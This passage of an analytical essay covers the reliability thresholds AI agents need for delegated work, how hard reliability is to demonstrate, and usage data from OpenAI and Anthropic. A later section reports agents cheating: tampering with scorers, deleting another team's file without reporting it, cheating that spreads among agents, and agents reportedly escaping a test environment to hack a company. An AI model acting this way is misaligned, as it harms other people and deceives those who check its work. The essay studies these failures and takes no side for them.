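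Longer tasks can have a lower reliability threshold because they are usually worth more. If work is worth $100 per hour of human time and any failure costs $10,000, a one-hour task requires 99% reliability, but a 16-hour task requires only 86%. With a constant hazard rate, an agent reaches 86% on 16-hour tasks once its 50% horizon is about 75 hours. It would need a 50% horizon of about 1,100 hours to reach 99%.

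Splitting the work into shorter tasks doesn't help in this example. A task half as long has about half the chance of failure, but it is also worth half as much, so no task length is worthwhile until the agent's 50% horizon passes 69 hours. Shorter tasks do help when they also limit the damage, for instance when each has a small budget the agent can't exceed.

### Cheap checks and reversible actions

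A check before the work takes effect can lower the threshold a great deal. If a check costs c, catches a share d of failures and never rejects good work, and the user simply drops whatever fails it, delegation pays when

p > (c + (1 − d)L) / (V + (1 − d)L)

With a $100 gain, a $10,000 loss and a $5 check, the thresholds are as follows.

| Share of failures the check catches | Success rate needed |
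|---|---|
| No check | 99.0% |
| 90% | 91.4% |
| 99% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

This is why a 50% horizon can already be useful. With a perfect $5 check, an agent that completes half its tasks earns $45 per task on average, and the other half go back to a person who has lost little by letting the agent try. But the check has to be accurate and cheap. If it misses a tenth of failures, the agent still needs a success rate above 90%. A perfect check that costs $60 would require a 60% success rate, because the user pays for it on every attempt.

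Programmers can test code before they release it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and that in some fields it requires the same expertise as doing the work.

Making actions reversible lowers L instead. If the user can undo any failure for $200, the threshold in the example falls from 99% to 67%. But even a few irreversible failures can remove most of this benefit. If one failure in ten can't be reversed and still costs $10,000, the average loss is $1,180 and the threshold rises back to 92%.

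Errors in OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 were relatively easy to detect and inexpensive to correct. The release included formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Withdrawing a paper also costs far less than recalling a medical device. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

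### Demonstrating that an agent is reliable enough

Once a company knows what success rate it needs, it has to find out whether the agent reaches it. An agent with failure rate f gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this probability is only 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when failures are rare, the bound is

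f ≈ 3/n

This gives the earlier figures of about 300 trials without a failure for a 99% success rate and 3,000 for 99.9%. A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so showing a 99.9% success rate would take about 4,700 trials.

An agent that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail such a test. If its true success rate is 99.9%, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need to fail only about once in 13,000 trials.

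In *New Paper*, an essay accompanying their study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work requires between three and five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). Demonstrating five nines would take 300,000 trials without a failure. They also mention aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Test flights can't demonstrate that before an aircraft enters service, since 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock would need about 340 years, so engineers have to rely on analysing components and adding backups. This is harder for a language model, because its parts don't have separate, known failure rates.

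The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same population as the agent's future work. Benchmark trials rarely meet either condition. Because repeated runs on a task tend to give the same result, six runs on each of 500 tasks may provide little more evidence than 500 independent trials. With no failures, 500 trials support a claim of only 99.4% reliability.

The tasks also differ from real work. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most economically valuable labour, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. A random sample of ordinary tasks also won't capture the unusual requests that real users send or deliberate attempts to mislead an agent.

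Some passes aren't real successes, and they can make an agent look more reliable than it will be in use. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that solved evaluation tasks by finding information they wouldn't have in the setting the test was meant to imitate. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

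A company could instead gather trials from its own work, with a person checking every result. That removes most of these problems, but developers release new models every few months, and strictly speaking the count restarts with each one. A team that checks 20 tasks a day would need 150 days to reach 3,000, and by then it may well want to switch models.

### How often agents succeed at delegated work

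Some of the best published evidence on real work is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
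| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These rates alone don't determine which job is more suitable for an agent. A 79% success rate is poor if a missed fault wastes a week of computing time and nobody else is monitoring the run, while a 25% rate can be worthwhile if tests reliably identify the successful attempts.

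OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Researchers who learn what an agent is good at will raise its success rate just by giving it those tasks.

Success also fell less with length than a constant hazard rate would predict. If tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first, success should fall from 46% to about 21%, but the October figure was 35%. This could be because tasks differ in difficulty, or because researchers are more selective about the long tasks they delegate.

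METR's curve, drawn through the middle of each time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, the same October figure as in Ramez Naam's calculation for OpenAI. The 80% figures are uncertain because the curve has only two points in each month and both 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. Rounding in the percentages alone could change the small rise in the 80% horizon to a slight fall or to more than a doubling.

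An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain ones. If those were failures more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

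OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Some interviewees complained of poor research judgment and "AI slop". These findings fit the idea that an agent can fail more than half the time and still be valuable to an expert who quickly recognises bad work.

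### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and sampled nearly a million tool calls made through its public programming interface. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

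These times aren't comparable with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is based on how long tasks take humans. People can also interrupt Claude Code or answer its questions.

The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users allow agents less autonomy than the agents can handle. Growing trust and more ambitious projects probably explain part of the increase. But users may have had good reason to be cautious, because longer turns wouldn't necessarily have ended well, and turn length doesn't show how serious the mistakes would have been.

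People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with about 750. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble, which takes less time per action. The default settings may account for part of the difference, since they require approval until the user changes them.

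The agent also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A well-timed question causes a small delay but prevents a likely failure, so the agent needs a lower success rate on the tasks it attempts alone. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

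Among tool calls through the public interface, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. The chance of an irreversible action grows with the length of a job. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figures mostly describe work that is unusually easy to check.

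### Failures that aren't random slips

The arithmetic so far assumes that each failure is an accident with a known cost. Agents also fail by cheating. A higher success rate does not necessarily reduce cheating, and a weak check may reward it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

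In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

The next table combines results from Gray Swan's page, Faisal's article and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

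| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the gap between the first two models may mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and random slips are unlikely to explain it. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut in most runs is following a tendency, probably one its training rewarded or failed to remove. The average doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in every scenario or nearly always in a few, a difference that would matter to a buyer.

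Retrying can make cheating more likely to succeed. Repeating a task until a checker accepts the result can filter out random slips, but it also selects for cheats that fool the checker. If an agent can't do a task honestly and each attempt has a 4% chance of producing a cheat that the checker accepts, the chance of an accepted cheat is 34% after ten attempts and 64% after 25.

Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.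 In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Thousands of trials in which single agents didn't cheat would therefore be weak evidence of how a team would behave.

A time horizon doesn't measure how severe a failure is or what the agent intended. Even after METR's reviewers have corrected for reward hacking, the horizon depends only on which runs pass. Handing in a program with a bug and deleting a colleague's files each count as one failure. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. On a success curve, that would count as one more failure, or as a pass if nobody noticed.

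Severity matters because L in the threshold formula is an average, and a few severe failures can account for most of it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents and classes 41% as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. With invented costs of $10, $100, $1,000 and $100,000 respectively, the average is about $3,600 per incident, and severe incidents make up 94% of it. The reports are unverified and probably over-represent bad cases, but under almost any plausible costs, halving the number of severe failures would save more than halving all the others.

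### How long reliability will delay autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues expect unreliability to limit autonomous agents well after the agents become capable of the work. They require less reliability from tools that help a person, whose output someone reviews, than from agents that act unattended. For high-stakes unattended work, they consider three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) necessary, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also expect each further nine to be about as hard to achieve as the one before.

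Others expect a shorter delay. METR thinks horizons at higher success rates will follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. Agents' abilities are also growing quickly. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that on MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch, AI systems completed programming tasks that would take a person a week, although they couldn't solve the hardest ones. Many jobs also don't need 99.9% reliability, because some errors are acceptable or the work is easy to check.

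The two sides disagree less about the shape of progress than they seem to. If each additional nine of reliability takes equally long, failure rates fall exponentially, as they do when horizons keep doubling under a constant hazard. Going from 99% to 99.999% would then take about three years at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or almost six years at seven months per doubling. Rabanser and colleagues note that extending their linear trend would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they rightly reject that projection, since nothing suggests that the last failures will disappear as quickly as the first.

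The larger disagreement is about how much work needs those extra nines of reliability. For software that people can test before release, the delay already looks short, and OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily at success rates below 50%. For work where mistakes are expensive, permanent and hard to notice, Rabanser and colleagues have the stronger case. The delay for such work includes the time needed both to achieve reliability and to demonstrate it, and faster doubling doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate it.

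But companies may not wait that long, because the person who decides to delegate doesn't always bear the loss. In the example with a $100 gain and a $10,000 loss, a company that pays only a tenth of the damage will profit on average from any agent with a success rate above 91%. At 95%, it would gain an average of $45 per task while costing everyone else $450.
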